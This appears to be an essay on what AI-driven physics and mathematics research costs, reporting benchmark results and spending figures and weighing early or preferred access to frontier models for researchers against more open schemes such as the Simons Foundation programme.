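Most physicists don't need special access for ordinary calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes Suvrat Raju's test, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems. The test used off-the-shelf agents, and running Astra on the whole set cost less than $150. Without web access, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 92%.

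One of the problems shows the kind of work the money pays for. It involves a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, similar to a five-dimensional case treated in a published paper. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically without making errors at the endpoints, where the equations are badly behaved. Raju, a co-author of the earlier paper, needed about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts who could have solved it before modern agents would have needed several days.

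They caution that their problems test whether models can apply known techniques to new cases, which is a separate skill from choosing a good question or turning it into a calculation. Some contributors had used AI to work out their answers, so a few solutions may have leaked to the AI companies. One of the two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, but this is unlikely to have skewed the result, since an OpenAI model came first.

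Longer tasks are also affordable. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on physics research from start to finish, reports an average cost of about $27 per task for Astra at its highest effort setting. Half the tasks cost $15 or less, and one in twenty cost more than $91.

The nine-loop calculation Anthropic did in response to Matt von Hippel's challenge cost more, at one to two thousand dollars. In *It Got to My Field*, von Hippel wrote that the company had not used an internal model and that the calculation followed "a clear recipe" from earlier papers. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with far less help from AI. Von Hippel had not seen the model's logs, and Anthropic had paid him to write about the work on its site. But he expected other scientists to try similar problems soon and expose any exaggeration.

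OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for an effort similar to the Navier–Stokes proof, Live Science reported. Woit cited an estimate of more than $10 million. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower than the customer price. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models generate.

| Work | Approximate cost | Model | Could outsiders use the model? |
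|---|---|---|---|
| One problem in TheoPhysEval | Under $3 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| One task in FrontierPhysics | $27 on average | GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | Yes |
| Nine-loop amplitude | $1,000 to $2,000 | Claude | Yes, by von Hippel's account |
| Navier–Stokes proof | $15 million at customer prices | Internal OpenAI model | No |

A physicist with a research grant could pay for any of the first three, and von Hippel remarked that he had applied for grants that included more than $1,000 a year for travel. The fourth would cost more than twice KITP's annual operating income, and no outsider could have bought it anyway, because the model was not for sale.

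OpenAI had both an unreleased model and a huge amount of computing power, so the Navier–Stokes case doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers in October suggests that the model alone can be a large advantage. The company said it had applied the next version of Astra to 4,000 open problems and obtained the proofs with simple prompts. Some of the proofs were wrong, as Woit noted, but outsiders could not try the same approach with the same model.

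The advantage of early access may not last long. Kagan-Kans reports that leading models could solve about 60% of Raju's problems when he gave a talk in September. By the time the full set was ready, Astra was solving nearly 90%, and correcting the human answers raised its score to 98%. A physicist who got Astra a month before everyone else would have been far ahead, but only for that month. A lead that short would hardly matter for most research, but it could decide who gets the credit when several groups are close to the same result, as Buckmaster and Alpöge discovered. If Tao was right, they might well have finished the problem with public models, and OpenAI's resources mainly let it finish first.

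The importance of the new institute depends on what "preferred access" means. Free subscriptions would save its members some money. Unreleased models or millions of dollars' worth of computing would give them a real advantage over other quantum gravity researchers. Woit's account does not make clear which of these they are asking for.

Even equal access wouldn't prevent all scooping. Anthropic did the nine-loop calculation with a model that outsiders could use, and only afterwards contacted Lance Dixon, the expert who checked the answer. Von Hippel had expected the company to talk to an academic first. He asked it to do that before trying any of the other problems on his list, partly out of politeness and partly because experts would know how to check the answers.

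### Starting with a few experts

A lab has decent reasons to give a new model to a few experts first. Very few people can tell whether an answer about quantum gravity is right, and mistakes they find before release won't mislead everyone else. Chandra and colleagues show how useful specialists can be, since they needed contributors from many fields to write their questions. But they tested off-the-shelf agents, so this argument supports only a short period of early access before a model goes on sale.

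Scarcity is a better argument, because no lab could give every theorist $15 million of computing, and a small pilot might show which problems deserve it. Somebody still has to choose who gets the computing, and the institute's members would be poor judges if they were also the main applicants.

Labs also restrict some models for security. *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, describes how Anthropic announced in April that only selected companies could use Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and repairing software flaws. The chosen partners were US corporations. A general-purpose model that is good at physics may also be good at hacking, so a lab could reasonably want to know who its early users are. According to *Model access for third parties*, outside organisations can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for cybersecurity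 work. A lab could vet physicists in the same way without forming a secret group.

The main argument against early access is that theorists compete for jobs, grants and credit, and a favoured group would have an advantage over colleagues who didn't know they could apply. Young physicists and those at poorer universities would probably suffer most, because they have the fewest contacts at the labs. The problem is worse when the labs themselves compete. AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group, has asked them to stop trying advanced problems on models nobody else can use.

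Dependence on AI companies is a slower problem. Once a field has reorganised its work around their models, it has little protection if a company raises the price or withdraws access. The newsletter essay *This year's NASEM meeting* complains that even reluctant academics are being "frog-marched" into subscriptions. It quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, whose colleague thought graduate students were crazy to pay $200 a month for the best models. Buzzard replied that any PhD student who was not paying it was crazy. That is $2,400 a year, which many students cannot afford unless a well-funded department covers it.

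Free access removes the cost but may make people slower to criticise the company that provides it. Andreas Karch, who gets his ChatGPT subscription free from OpenAI, contributed to the test on which Astra got a nearly perfect score. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, which depended on numerical answers that anyone can check. But physicists who get their best tools from a lab might not bother to complain about how it announces its results, and that would be hard to detect.

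von Hippel dealt with this risk well when he wrote for Anthropic. He told his readers that the company had paid him and that the rate was about the middle of what he earned from journalism. He let it suggest only light edits, and avoided signing anything, even a confidentiality agreement, so that he could report any pressure. The institute's members could do much the same by publishing their names and what each lab gives them.

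### More open ways to share access

OpenAI already had a public programme offering scientists free access to its frontier models. By early August it had released a promotional video for the programme, and Woit noticed that three of the four scientists featured were Xi Yin, Eva Silverstein and Nathaniel Craig, who went on to organise the KITP conference. The video was an earlier public sign of their ties to OpenAI, although Woit did not report whether it mentioned their positions at the company. A public programme is fairer than a private arrangement if anyone can apply, but OpenAI still decides who gets access.

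The Simons Foundation, which also funds KITP, announced a more independent scheme on 15 October, just before the conference. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $15 million in money and resources, with each company supplying $5 million. The foundation manages the awards, partly through an open call for proposals. The money is for mathematics, but the companies will also give models and computing to basic science researchers the foundation supports. David Spergel, the foundation's president, said that the community should lead discussions of how to use these tools, "not any single company or institution".

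The scheme avoids most of the objections to the reported group, because applicants know it exists and a physicist who criticises OpenAI doesn't have to ask OpenAI for help. But researchers who already have the foundation's support are likely to be well established. The whole programme is also worth only about as much as OpenAI's cost estimate for one Navier–Stokes effort, so it can pay for many ordinary calculations but not for competing with a lab.

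Smaller organisations have similar plans. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invites open applications for grants, office space and computing, to keep AI-driven science from becoming too concentrated. FirstPrinciples, an organisation that works on AI and fundamental science, plans open-source tools and shared computing. Digital Watch's *MIT researchers outline future of AI and physical sciences* reports that participants in a 2025 workshop at MIT also called for stronger computing infrastructure and shared data.

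Shared computers can't run a company's private model, so physicists who wanted independence from the labs would have to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. How much they would lose is unclear. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 54%, against Astra's 98%. The gap was much smaller in *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce and extend published research. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored a total of 140 out of 153 on 29 tasks, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 130 and beat Sol on four of them. Open-weight models are probably good enough for a lot of everyday work, but they would leave a physicist at a disadvantage on harder calculations.

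After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Woit proposed that mathematicians adopt a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to explain exactly how they got the result. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to publish the training data, which agents it used, and what prompts it gave them and when. Others could then learn from the method, and the dated prompts would show what the company knew at each stage. He admitted that disputes involving training data would still be difficult. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the work without the model, so disclosure would help much more with disputes over credit than with unequal access.
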